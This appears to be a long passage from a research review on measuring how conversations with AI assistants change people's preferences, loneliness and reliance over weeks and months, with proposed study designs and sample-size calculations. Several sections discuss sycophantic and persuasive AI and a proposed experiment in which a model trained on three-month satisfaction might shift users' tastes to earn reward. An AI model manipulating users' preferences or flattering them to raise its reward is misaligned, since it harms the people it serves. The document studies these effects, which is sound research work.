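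Rani and colleagues suggest that people partly recovered between sessions, because their accuracy at the start of a session fell less than their accuracy at the end. That is plausible, but the interval around the smaller decline runs from −15.3 to +1.7 points, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no recovery to full recovery.

All 67 people used the AI, so boredom or fatigue could also explain the decline. By week 4, participants had already done the procedure twice, and the last part of the session had more items than at week 0. A group that judged the same items without ever using the AI would have shown how much of the decline came from the procedure.

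Larger experiments with such a comparison group found a similar effect within one session. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) tested 1,222 people on arithmetic and reading comprehension. After 10 to 15 minutes, those who had used an AI and then lost access to it performed worse and gave up more often than those who had never had it. A short session can therefore reveal some dependence on help. It is much less certain that the problem deepens over a month, because that evidence comes from 67 people without a comparison group.

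### Two weeks without AI

A growing problem for trials that add conversations is that many participants already use AI. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, a third of participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year. A few extra minutes of conversation a day may add little to habits formed over years.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, tested the effect of giving up AI assistants rather than using them. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for fourteen days and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked people's ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. Because both groups gave up AI, differences between them were less likely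 to merely reflect what people expected from giving it up.

Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for work and other practical tasks. Even so, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group than in the one-day group. The fourteen-day group also met more people in person, and the gap in daily social contact widened over the two weeks. Some of its members described asking relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from an AI.

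Two weeks after people could use AI again, the difference in loneliness remained, at 0.16 standard deviations. It may not have grown, since the first figure is an average over the whole break and the second comes from a single later survey that fewer people answered. Differences in people's sense of competence and autonomy appeared only in that later survey, so a study that ended with the break would have missed them.

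The lasting difference in loneliness has at least two possible explanations. People may have revived friendships during the break and kept them up, or they may have continued to use AI less, in which case part of the treatment was still going on. The fourteen-day group reported lower AI use at the follow-up, but ChatGPT records from the 326 people who shared them showed no significant difference between the groups.

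The effects are small, and dropout was uneven. About 86% of the fourteen-day group completed the survey at the end of the break, compared with 74% of the one-day group. Zhao and colleagues obtained similar estimates when they adjusted for this. They also recruited only people who would accept $40 a week to stop using AI, which probably excluded those most attached to it. This may be partly why the break had no significant effect on people's emotional state, even though some participants in the four-week trial felt sad about losing their AI.

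### What withdrawal can and can't show

Withdrawal trials test the effects of habits that people formed before the study. Loneliness fell more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but their daily minutes of use made no difference. We would expect this if the effects of AI use build up too slowly for a four-week trial to capture. However, people who signed up for ChatGPT early may differ from later users in other ways.

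A withdrawal trial measures only the part of an effect that reverses during the break. If months of use have raised someone's loneliness by L, and a share r of that increase remains after two weeks without AI, the measured improvement is L × (1 − r).

| Effect of earlier use (L) | Share left after the break (r) | Measured improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 standard deviations | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 0.8 | 0.1 |
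| 0.5 standard deviations | 1 | 0 |

These invented figures show how a small improvement could come from a small effect that disappears or a large one that mostly remains. A trial that takes AI away would not detect a permanent effect. If years of use had convinced someone that AI is conscious, two weeks without it might not change their mind, and it would look as if AI had never influenced them. Trials that add conversations can detect such a belief forming, as long as it forms within the trial.

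The calculation also ignores what people do instead of using AI. The participants who called a friend for advice replaced a conversation with an AI with a conversation with a person. Their loneliness might have fallen less if they had spent the time watching television. The result therefore compares AI with whatever replaces it. A two-party simulation can't reproduce this kind of trial, because removing the assistant leaves the simulated user with nobody to talk to.

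### Which outcomes a single episode would misjudge

Even a perfect simulation of people's first conversation would get many of these outcomes wrong. The table groups the outcomes by how they changed over time and compares them with what such a simulation would have shown.

| Pattern | Outcome | Work | What a single episode would have found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faded | The warm AI's advantage in engagement | Kirk and colleagues | Too large an effect |
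| Faded | Better mood after talking with a warm AI | Kirk and colleagues | Too large an effect |
| Stayed level | Equal helpfulness of warm and cold AI | Kirk and colleagues | The right answer |
| Stayed level | Seeing a warm AI as more like a friend | Kirk and colleagues | Uncertain, since the first measurement came after a week |
| Stayed level | Greater willingness to take problems to a sycophantic AI | Ibrahim and colleagues | Uncertain, for the same reason |
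| Stayed level | Conviction about a familiar subject | Carrillo and colleagues | Uncertain, since nobody measured it before the first conversation |
| Grew | Feeling that a sycophantic AI understands you | Ibrahim and colleagues | Too small an effect |
| Grew, mainly in the last week | Sadness at parting from the AI | Kirk and colleagues | Too small an effect |
| Grew | Loss of accuracy after using the AI | Rani and colleagues | None of the later decline |
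| Detected only after repetition | Interest in AI companionship and belief in AI consciousness | Kirk and colleagues | Unknown immediately, and no detectable effect a month later |
| Changed at an unknown rate | Preference for AI emotional support | Shi and colleagues | Unknown |
| Appeared after the break | Competence and autonomy | Zhao and colleagues | No effect |

After twenty sessions, people still found the warm AI more engaging than the cold one, so a single episode would have ranked the two correctly.

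The first session alone would have been a less reliable guide to how topics compare. In the same trial, people who discussed personal matters initially rated the AI 2.6 points more engaging than those who discussed policy, but this advantage shrank by about 0.22 points per session. On the researchers' fitted line, it disappears at around session 13 and then reverses. This is weaker evidence than a direct comparison on the last day, but it suggests that the ranking reversals described earlier can happen in real people within a month.

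The growing effects are harder to turn into rules for a simulator. An effect might grow because each conversation adds to what remains of the last one's effect, as in the earlier formula for weekly conversations, or because people respond more strongly to each new conversation. Apart from the withdrawal trial, none of these trials measured people again after the repeated contact ended. The trials can't separate these explanations or show how quickly the total effect would fade.

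The trials do show that a longer optimization horizon could make an assistant more or less warm, depending on what the developer rewards. If a company trains an assistant on how engaging people find it, extending the horizon from one session to a month would weaken the incentive to be warm, because the warm AI's advantage shrinks. If the company instead rewards people's intention to come back for companionship, the longer horizon could strengthen that incentive, because the warm versions raised this intention over the month. A simulated user with a single "satisfaction" score can't represent both effects, since the same people can enjoy an assistant less and still want more of its company.

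## Observed preference change over months without an experiment

The trials above compare randomly assigned groups, so changes that would have happened anyway largely cancel out. Surveys and chat records can cover months or years, but they usually lack such a comparison. Suppose liking for shares rises 12 points over three months among people who use an assistant, and 9 points among similar people who don't. The assistant accounts for 3 points, but a researcher who followed only its users would attribute all 12 to it.

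In the 28-day ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues, participants' reported loneliness and socializing both fell. The trial had no group without the chatbot, so, as *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* points out, both changes may reflect trends in the general population.

The opposite error is also possible. An assistant that keeps recommending what someone liked last year may hold back a change that would otherwise have happened. This is influence under Carroll and colleagues' definition, but the person's ratings would stay the same.

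### Thirteen weeks of everyday preferences

*HorizonBench* also measured how quickly people's everyday preferences change, surveying 160 people seven times over 13 weeks and collecting 83,024 ratings. At each survey, participants rated 52 preferences on a seven-point scale, including preferences about spicy food, crowded places and competition. They also described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect. At the next survey, they reported whether the experience had happened and rated the same six preferences again.

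The researchers counted an event as changing preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. This was true of 17.5% of the 470 events that had happened or were under way and had complete ratings, with a 95% interval of 13.2% to 21.9%. The figure depends heavily on the threshold:

| Smallest move that counts | Events with two to five such moves | Average size of those moves |
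|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 69.6% | 1.57 points |
| 2 points | 45.7% | 2.60 points |
| 3 points | 17.5% | 3.64 points |
| 4 points | 6.6% | 4.45 points |

The average size rises with the threshold because each row leaves out changes below its threshold, so the 3.64 points are not an estimate of how far an event usually shifts a preference. Participants also chose the six preferences because the event might affect them, so the rates are probably higher than for preferences in general.

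Some of the changes may be ordinary inconsistency. In the political survey that Bang and colleagues used, people switched sides on an issue in 8.1% of cases within ten days. *HorizonBench* doesn't report how often a rating changes by three points when nothing has happened.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If each of the six ratings has an independent chance q of moving by three points for no reason, the share of events that would appear to change preferences is:

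1 − (1 − q)⁶ − 6q(1 − q)⁵ − q⁶

This comes to 3% if q is 5%, 11% if q is 10% and 18% if q is 13%, so inconsistency in about one rating in eight could produce the whole result. But the events that counted would then have averaged about 2.2 large moves, and they averaged 2.6. Large moves tended to occur together, which could be because one event changed several preferences, or because some people answered carelessly or were in an unusual mood that day.

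Events that didn't happen could help settle this. If preferences moved almost as often when a trip fell through as when it went ahead, the trip was probably not the cause. The researchers excluded delayed and cancelled events from their calculation and didn't use them as a comparison group. They released the data, so someone else could make the comparison, although a cancelled trip may itself put a person off traveling.

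The panel also doesn't isolate natural change. About 87% of participants worked in data annotation or AI training, and nearly all were under 40. Many of them probably used AI systems during the 13 weeks, so the ratings would include any changes those systems caused.

Whatever their cause, shifts this common would make an assistant's effect hard to detect. If someone had six such events in three months, and each had an independent 17.5% chance of being followed by a large shift, they would have about a two-in-three chance of at least one large shift.

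Participants also predicted their own ratings at every later survey. *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2003) describes people's tendency to overestimate how much their future tastes will resemble their present ones. If the participants had this bias, their forecasts would show less change than their later ratings. *HorizonBench* doesn't report how accurate the forecasts were, so it's unclear how far a study could rely on people's predictions that a change will last.

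### What people ask their assistants

Chat records can cover longer periods than the panel, but they contain requests rather than ratings. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) studied how often people ask AI systems to settle subjective personal questions for them. They count "Does this text mean that she is upset?" as treating the system as an oracle, but not a request for several ways to read the text. A language model sorted the messages, and its labels agreed substantially with those of two human annotators.

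The researchers report that oracle use in public data increased from 2023 to 2026, but the evidence for a trend covers only February 2023 to May 2024 and comes from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT models. Among personal questions, requests to interpret a situation or judge something became more common, while requests to lay out possible approaches became less common. As a share of all prompts, only the rise in requests for interpretation was statistically significant. The 2026 data are a single snapshot of a separate group of 1,058 people.

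The longer record comes from 52 Americans who donated their ChatGPT or Claude histories, which contain 140,834 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026. The oracle share of their personal questions rose fairly steadily, with a correlation of 0.80 with time. That correlation measures how closely the quarterly shares follow a straight line, not how fast they rose.

In a more detailed analysis of the last two years, the odds of a user asking the AI to make a decision rose by 35% a year in messages about work but did not change significantly in messages about relationships. Requests to write something for the user became less common in both areas, and their odds fell by 59% a year in messages about relationships.

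Cheng and colleagues recruited donors who regularly used an assistant for personal matters and had held more than 50 conversations. People who had tried asking for advice and given up would not have qualified, so the donated records may overstate how much reliance grows among users in general. Of the 139 people who qualified, 87 didn't complete the study.

Records still have an important advantage over surveys because people are poor judges of their own use of AI. Only 12 of the 52 donors correctly named their most frequent kind of request. Asking the AI to decide was the most common kind in the records but came fourth in the donors' own rankings.

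### New users or changed users

A trend across all users can appear without any individual changing. Suppose 100 people ask an assistant to decide for them in 20% of their messages, and then 100 new users join who do so in 40% of theirs. If everyone sends the same number of messages, the overall share rises from 20% to 30%, although nobody's habits have changed.

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, found that much of the change in use of Microsoft's Bing Copilot happened in this way. They followed 11,905 users between April and September 2024, excluding anyone who had used it in the previous three months so that most would be new. Across all users, simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of tasks, while requests to generate text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Individuals changed much less; for example, the linguistic complexity of their messages rose by 6–10%. Population-level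 changes were about three times as large as the same changes within individual users, and differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large.

Heavy users behaved differently from light users from the beginning, so practice was not the main cause of their habits. A simulation in which every user starts in the same state and differences come only from experience would not reproduce these initial differences.

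These findings concern the kinds of task people bring to an assistant, which can stay the same while their preferences change. For example, someone who becomes a vegetarian may keep asking for recipes. Individual changes in opposite directions could also cancel out in the averages, as Hicke and Tomlinson acknowledge.

People also seem to settle quickly into ways of phrasing requests. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, examined about 140,000 WildChat sessions from 7,955 users. Phrasing habits formed within a handful of sessions, and patterns people used early were 5 to 50 times more likely to recur. The researchers identified users by anonymized internet address, so some "users" may be several people who share a connection.

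If these habits form in early conversations, a short simulation might cover the most important period for studying them. But a real assistant also talks with people whose habits are already fixed.

The arrival of new users could explain some or all of the WildChat trend in oracle use. This is less likely for the donated histories, which come from the same 52 people, though those people may have started using AI at different times.

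### Models that change during the record

The assistant may change while researchers follow the same people. In the WildChat sessions, people who switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 began to vary their phrasing again. A simulation that uses one model throughout would not reproduce that effect.

Cheng and colleagues found good experimental evidence that an assistant's behavior affects what people ask. They reanalyzed 95,405 messages from the three-week trial in which Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned people to a sycophantic, challenging or neutral AI. Oracle requests made up 5.4% of messages to the sycophantic AI, 5.5% to the challenging one and 4.4% to the neutral one. The share also rose significantly over the three weeks with the sycophantic AI. But it rose with the neutral AI too, though not significantly, so the trial doesn't establish that sycophancy makes such requests grow faster.

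Finding the cause of a trend is much harder without random assignment. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analyzed more than 500,000 interactions that Claude users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. They looked for conversations in which Claude could distort someone's beliefs, value judgments or actions, for instance by confirming a conspiracy theory or dictating a breakup message. These conversations became more common, rising sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

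The rise coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued over several months, so the release alone probably doesn't explain it. A shift toward the riskiest subjects can't fully explain it either, because the rise also appeared within those subjects. People may have become more willing to discuss their problems, or more vulnerable people may have started to leave ratings.

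Better models alone could produce such a rise. Suppose that 5 of every 100 ratings concern a risky conversation and 50 are complaints about basic failures. If improvements halve the complaints, risky conversations make up 5 of 75 ratings, or 6.7%, although their number hasn't changed. Sharma and colleagues did not follow individual users, so they can't tell whether anyone changed over the year.

### Life events that change both preferences and AI use

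One of the 52 donors described asking AI to make decisions during stressful periods or when facing big choices, then wanting to work things out alone once life returned to normal. Any study based on records will have difficulty separating the effects of such life changes from the effects of using AI. For example, a new parent may come to prefer quiet weekends and also start asking an assistant about babies every night. Their preferences and AI use would change together even if the assistant had no influence on the preferences.

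Researchers sometimes try to tell cause from effect by checking which change came first. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* reports a 12-month study of social chatbot use in four countries. When the researchers measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, increased chatbot use predicted increased loneliness. When they used a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted later increases in chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected. The apparent order of events therefore depended on how they measured loneliness.

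The surveys also measured timing coarsely. According to PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, each survey asked about the previous four months, in which someone could become lonely, turn to a chatbot and feel better again. Even knowing which came first wouldn't establish a cause. For example, a divorce might lead someone to start talking to a chatbot in May and to lose touch with shared friends by the autumn.

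Dropout is a larger problem in studies this long. In the same 12-month study, 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking with AI characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. It concludes that sustained AI companionship predicts less contact with people and, through that, lower well-being. The researchers used a statistical correction for dropout, but its accuracy depends on assumptions about why people didn't return.

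By the second survey, 108 of those 439 people no longer used any chatbot. A simulation of a year's use would need to include people who quit, and preferably their reasons. Someone who quits because a chatbot made them unhappy affects the results differently from someone who found a partner and lost interest.

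## Study designs that could measure influence at different horizons

Some of the studies above followed people for months after a single conversation, while others had people hold many conversations but mostly stopped measuring when the conversations ended. A study that randomly varied the number of conversations and kept measuring afterwards could let researchers estimate the rates they now have to assume in simulations.

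### One study in detail

Suppose participants rate from 0 to 100 how much they prefer cycling to walking as everyday exercise. A persuasive AI argues for cycling, a neutral AI talks about exercise without favoring either, and a third group has no conversations. The researchers randomly vary the following:

| What varies | Values |
|---|---|
| The AI | Persuasive, neutral or none |
| Number of sessions | 1, 5 or 20 |
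| Spacing | Daily or weekly |
| Follow-up after the last session | Immediately, or after 1, 3 or 10 months |

A single session has no spacing, so there are five schedules. Pairing each of the two AIs with all five schedules makes ten groups, and the no-AI group is the eleventh.

Twenty daily sessions take less than three weeks, but twenty weekly ones take more than four months. If everyone began on the same day, some groups would finish in summer and others in winter, when cycling is less appealing. Researchers can avoid this by surveying everyone in week 1 and staggering the first sessions so that every group has its last session in week 20. All the follow-ups then fall on the same dates, and researchers can use a single no-AI group to measure how much preferences change without the sessions.

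The neutral AI serves as a comparison because talking about exercise twenty times could change someone's preferences even if nobody argues for anything. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a comparison group can matter. It reanalyzes an experiment by Corbett and Tangen in which 375 people discussed a psychology misconception with an AI that corrected it, read a textbook passage, or talked with a neutral AI. Belief in the misconception was 36.6 points lower in the corrective AI group than in the neutral AI group right after the conversation, and 20.8 points lower two months later.

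Forgetting could explain only 6.0 points of this 15.8-point loss, the amount by which belief rose in the corrective AI group. The other 9.8 points came from a fall in belief in the neutral AI group. That fall may be partly the usual drift of extreme ratings toward the middle, because the experiment used whichever misconception each person believed most strongly. A no-AI group would show whether the neutral conversation contributed to the fall.

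### Which comparison identifies what

| What the researchers want to know | What they compare |
|---|---|
| Natural change | The no-AI group's ratings at the start and later |
| The effect of conversation itself | The neutral AI and no-AI groups on the same date |
| Decay | The gap between the persuasive and neutral AI groups right after the last session, and the same gap months later |
| Accumulation | That gap after 20 sessions and after 1 session, at the same follow-up |
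| Habituation | What the 20th session adds and what a first session adds |
| The effect of calendar time | 20 daily sessions and 20 weekly sessions |

Measuring habituation requires an extra measurement because the total change after twenty sessions also depends on how much people forgot between sessions. The researchers could question a random half of each group just before the last session and the other half just after it. The difference between the halves is what that session added. The one-session group has its only session in the same week, so its difference is what a session adds for someone new to the arguments.

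A person who already rates cycling at 90 on a 100-point scale can move up only ten more points, so a small shift could look like habituation. To check, researchers could add a session in which the same AI argues about an unrelated topic. If the AI is as persuasive in that session as it is with newcomers, people have tired of the original arguments or are too near the top of the scale to move much further. If it is less persuasive, they have probably tired of the AI.

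The three invented people from the earlier illustration show why the study needs both repetition and delay. Ines keeps half of her shift from week to week, Tom keeps 90%, and Ruth keeps 90% but responds less to each new session. With weekly sessions, their shifts would be:

| | Ines | Tom | Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right after 1 session | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Four weeks after 1 session | 0.6 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
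| Right after 5 sessions | 19 | 41 | 21 |
| Four weeks after 5 sessions | 1.2 | 27 | 14 |
| Right after 20 sessions | 20 | 88 | 6 |

A delay distinguishes Ines from Tom and Ruth, and repetition distinguishes Tom from Ruth. None of the first three rows clearly distinguishes all three.

The comparison between daily and weekly sessions is the most relevant to simulation. A simulator that counts only turns would produce the same result for both schedules. Real people might shift more with daily sessions because they have less time to forget, or more with weekly sessions because a repeated argument regains some of its persuasiveness during the week. Either result would show that the simulator needs a rule for elapsed time.

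Researchers can also learn more from returning participants by randomly assigning them again. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) did this in a three-country study of fact-checking support. At the second wave, a week later, it measured how much each group had changed relative to the control group, then randomly assigned a new round of support. In the cycling study, a second random assignment could show whether people who have already encountered a persuasive AI respond differently to the next one.

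### AI systems trained for different horizons

The study so far measures what a persuasive AI does to people. To learn whether a longer optimization horizon gives an AI more incentive to influence people, the researchers would have to train AI systems without telling them to persuade anyone.

Researchers could start by training two copies of a model that recommends exercise plans, rewarding one for how satisfied people are right after a session and the other for how satisfied they are three months later. Either copy could increase its reward by fitting plans to people's tastes or by shifting their tastes toward plans that are easier to recommend. A third copy without this training would serve as the baseline.

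Collecting the three-month reward from people would take three months for each round of training, so ten rounds would take two and a half years. Most researchers would use simulated users instead, and the simulator's assumed rate of forgetting would affect what the long-horizon copy learns. Testing the finished systems on people shows whether the strategies still work at people's actual rate of forgetting.

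The human test has to last at least as long as the training horizon. Suppose the short-horizon copy's effect on people's preferences falls from 8 points on the first day to 1 point after three months, while the long-horizon copy's effect grows from 3 points to 6 over the same period. A researcher who tested only on the first day would wrongly conclude that a longer horizon makes an AI less manipulative. People also need to keep using the system throughout the test, because if an AI's strategy takes twelve weeks, a single session shows only the beginning of it.

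*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which Facebook switched off some of its quality rules, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. These users were more active than others by most measures after one month, but less active after two years. A system trained on one-month activity would have learned to drop the rules.

A further survey at ten months would show whether the long-horizon copy's influence outlasts the period it was trained for. The researchers should also count manipulative tactics in the transcripts, since an AI may try to influence people and fail. If the two copies have the same effect on people, the researchers should check whether the long-horizon copy earned more three-month reward than the other during training. If it didn't, the training may have failed, as it did at ten steps in the experiments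 by Williams and colleagues.

### How many people the study needs

A common rule for comparing two groups is:

n = 16 × σ² / δ²

Here n is the number of people in each group, σ is the standard deviation of their ratings (how widely the ratings vary), and δ is the effect the researchers want to detect. A study of this size has about an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded, where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% chance.

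Suppose the standard deviation is 25 points. The table uses the immediate and later effects that Hackenburg and colleagues measured, 12.9 and 1.9 points.

| People needed per group | To detect 12.9 points | To detect 1.9 points |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 60 | about 2,800 |
| Simple rule, if 31% drop out | 87 | about 4,000 |
| Adjusting for a first rating that correlates 0.5 with the last | 45 | about 2,100 |
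| Adjusting for a first rating that correlates 0.7 with the last | 31 | about 1,400 |

The later effect is about a seventh of the immediate one, so detecting it takes about 46 times as many people. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect.

Adjusting for a baseline rating reduces the number of participants a study needs, because much of the variation in ratings comes from differences between people that existed before the study. If the first and last ratings have correlation ρ, the adjustment multiplies that number by 1 − ρ². The correlation probably falls over ten months, so the adjustment helps less in long studies, where researchers need it most. Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for starting attitudes and used several conversations from many participants, which helps explain how they detected a 1.9-point effect with 2,782 people in total.

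The required sample size also depends on the standard deviation. In the misconception experiment it was about 30 points after two months, which would raise the simple estimate for detecting a 1.9-point effect from about 2,800 to 3,900 participants per group.

Showing that an effect has shrunk takes far fewer people than showing that some of it remains. Detecting a fall of 11 points, from 12.9 to 1.9, would take about 165 people per group at each date. That is double the number that the rule gives, because the study would compare two gaps between groups instead of measuring one. Finding a one-point difference between the lasting effects of daily and weekly sessions would take 10,000 people per group.

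A study with all eleven groups would need about 30,000 people at the ten-month survey, so a realistic first study would test fewer schedules. It could also have one AI argue for cycling and another argue for walking. If each AI shifts people 1.9 points toward its side, the groups end up 3.8 points apart, and about 700 people per group are enough. Natural change cancels out because it affects both groups, but the comparison can't show whether one AI caused most of the gap.

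Existing long studies are far smaller. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) followed up with the participants of a five-week experiment a year later. Of the original 149 people, 114 answered, 69 from the group assigned to use AI for social and emotional purposes and 45 from the group that carried on as usual. By the rule above, comparing groups of this size could reliably detect a difference of about 14 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 25. That might be enough to detect the effect of a conversation that has just ended, but it is much too coarse to detect what remains months later. The researchers instead studied whether people's motives for using AI predicted problematic use a year later, which doesn't depend on comparing the two groups.

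### Dropout, questioning and changing technology

Dropout distorts results most when people's reasons for leaving depend on their group. If people tired of hearing about cycling quit the persuasive AI group, those who remain will be the ones who liked the argument. In the misconception experiment, 88% of the corrective AI group and 80% of the neutral AI group answered after two months. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues tested how much this mattered by assuming that the missing people in one group held beliefs up to 30 points higher or lower than predicted. The gap between the corrective and neutral AI groups still shrank significantly under every assumption.

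Another check is to calculate "Lee bounds", as Hackenburg and colleagues did. Researchers remove enough people from the group with the higher return rate to make the two rates equal. Removing the people with the highest ratings gives one limit on the effect, and removing those with the lowest ratings gives the other. A rough calculation for the misconception experiment puts each limit about 5 points from the original estimate. With limits that wide, an effect of 20.8 points would still be well above zero, but an effect of 1.9 points could not be distinguished from zero. A study of small lasting effects therefore needs nearly equal return rates.

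Keeping dropout similar across groups is hard when one group has twenty sessions and another has one. Researchers could give everyone twenty sessions and vary how many are about cycling, so that everyone has the same workload and familiarity with the AI. Pay and flexibility also help. Kirk and colleagues paid bonuses for completed weeks and let people miss one session a week. In their study, 79% of participants attended every session.

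Repeated surveys can change people's answers. A person who has rated cycling five times may have thought about it more than people normally do, or may repeat an earlier number. The simplest remedy is to question most people at only one randomly chosen follow-up and a smaller group at all of them. If the two groups differ at ten months, the extra questions probably caused the difference. Disguising the follow-up as an unrelated survey, as Walter did, needs fewer participants but is only a partial remedy.

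A commercial AI may also change several times during a ten-month study. Kirk and colleagues avoided this by using a model whose weights are public, so they could run the same version throughout. But the model was much smaller than the leading systems, and a frozen model will be out of date by the time the results arrive. Researchers who use a commercial system can record its version at every session and stagger enrollment, so that an update reaches some participants in their second session and others in their fifteenth. According to Sigerson and colleagues, many long experiments on platforms really test a series of changes, and separating their effects is an open problem.

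Participants will also use AI systems outside the study. Some members of the no-AI group may ask ChatGPT which bicycle to buy, which would narrow the difference between the groups if ChatGPT pushes people in the same direction as the study's AI. Blocking other assistants is possible for two weeks, as the deactivation trial by Zhao and colleagues showed, but few people would accept it for ten months. A study this long would have to choose a subject that participants seldom discuss with an AI and ask them to share their usage records.

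### The ethics of causing a lasting change

The study tests whether an AI can change people for months, so if it finds a lasting effect, it will have changed its participants for that long. Cycling was chosen because it is harmless. Researchers can also choose changes that participants have asked for, such as going to bed earlier. However, people who want to change may keep a new preference longer than people who don't, and a mild preference about exercise may fade faster than a political conviction. Results from harmless subjects would therefore be only a rough guide to more serious ones.

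Telling participants the study's full purpose in advance would change the result. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), warnings reduced the effect of AI persuasion by 48% across two experiments with 3,208 people. If a warning also halved the lasting effect, the study would need about four times as many participants to detect it. As a compromise, participants could agree at the start to learn the full purpose only after the last survey. The researchers would then explain what the AI was trying to do and give them the arguments on the other side. Debriefing them earlier would undo the change the study is meant to measure.

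Kirk and colleagues held weekly debriefings and a longer one at the end, and gave participants a button to stop a conversation and report harm. Participants used the button only for technical problems. Safeguards like these work best for harm that participants notice, and a gradual change in preferences may not feel like harm. Researchers could therefore decide beforehand to stop the sessions if, for example, average well-being in one group falls by a certain amount.

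Withdrawal trials don't induce a new preference, so they are more acceptable for studying topics such as emotional dependence, but they can't detect a permanent effect.

### How Google measured learning to ignore advertisements

Internet companies have faced a similar measurement problem for years. A search engine that shows more ads earns more today, but its users may learn to ignore them. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, call this "ads blindness", and call the opposite, when users become more willing to click, "ads sightedness".

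Running two versions for several months doesn't measure this learning well. Suppose one group sees two advertisements per page and another sees four. The groups' clicks differ partly because of what is on the page today and partly because of what people have learned. The effect of today's page is usually much larger, and it varies with the season and with other updates to the system. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, 2015) found it basically impossible to correct for this with statistical models, so they changed the experiment instead.

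Their solution has three parts:

1. Before the experiment, both groups see the same number of advertisements, to confirm that they behave alike.
2. The groups then see different numbers of advertisements, usually for about three months.
3. Finally, both groups see the same number again. Any difference in how often they click must come from what they experienced earlier.

This design measures the change only at the end. To track it day by day, the researchers added a comparison group chosen anew each day. Users in this group saw four advertisements on that day only and had seen the usual number before. The long-term group saw the same pages that day, so a difference in clicks reflected the groups' different histories. The long-term group's willingness to click changed quickly at first, then more slowly as it approached a new level.

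Partly because of these results, Google cut the number of advertisements in its mobile search by about half over two years. The method identified users by cookies, small files that a browser stores, so it could lose track of someone who deleted them. It also measured average learning across many users rather than how any one person changed over time.

The same steps would work for AI assistants. After twenty weeks with either a persuasive or a neutral AI, everyone could use the neutral AI for a month. Differences in what they ask for or choose would come from their earlier conversations, since they would all be using the same system. Introducing a new group to the persuasive AI each week would show how quickly other people are getting used to it. Measuring what people choose would also reduce the need to question them repeatedly.

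### When a short-term measure can stand for a long-term one

Ten months is a long wait, so researchers would like to predict the lasting effect from early measurements. An early outcome used in place of a later one is called a surrogate. Cancer researchers, for example, sometimes use tumor size as a surrogate for survival.

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early outcomes into one prediction. They use two sets of data. An experiment shows how a treatment W affects the early outcomes S, but ends before anyone can observe the long-term outcome Y. A separate set of records contains S and Y for people whose treatment is unknown. From those records, the researchers estimate the surrogate index, which is the average long-term outcome for people with given early outcomes and background characteristics X:

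surrogate index = E[Y | S, X]

They then calculate the index for everyone in the experiment. The difference between the treated and untreated groups' average index is the estimated long-term effect. This depends on three assumptions:

- Treatment in the experiment is effectively random once the researchers account for background. Random assignment guarantees this.
- People with the same early outcomes and background have the same expected long-term outcome in both sets of data.
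- The treatment affects the long-term outcome only through the early outcomes. Among people with the same S and X, knowing who received the treatment would not improve a prediction of Y. This is the surrogacy assumption.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training program in California. Their estimate, based on employment and related records from the first six quarters, came close to the program's measured effect over nine years.

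Under the surrogacy assumption, two people who both rate cycling at 70 after talking with an AI should have the same expected rating ten months later, whichever AI they talked with. The assumption fails if one AI persuaded people with arguments they remember and the other pressed them until they agreed. A rating at the end of a simulated conversation has this weakness as a surrogate. Researchers could make the assumption more plausible by adding early measurements that might distinguish the two cases, such as a rating a week later, whether people can explain their reasons, and whether they have ridden a bicycle.

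The assumption is even harder to defend when people keep using the AI. Sigerson and colleagues point out that a permanent change to a service continues to affect users after the early measurements, so those measurements miss part of its effect. A surrogate is therefore better suited to predicting the lasting effect of one conversation than the effect of a year's use.

Experience from online platforms suggests that short-term results usually show the direction of a long-term effect. In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, 26 experts largely agreed that an effect seldom changes from positive to negative over time. In 200 Netflix experiments, decisions based on two weeks of data would have matched those based on two months in 95% of cases. The experts name changes to content quality as one of the exceptions, which may well include flattery or clickbait-like replies from an assistant.

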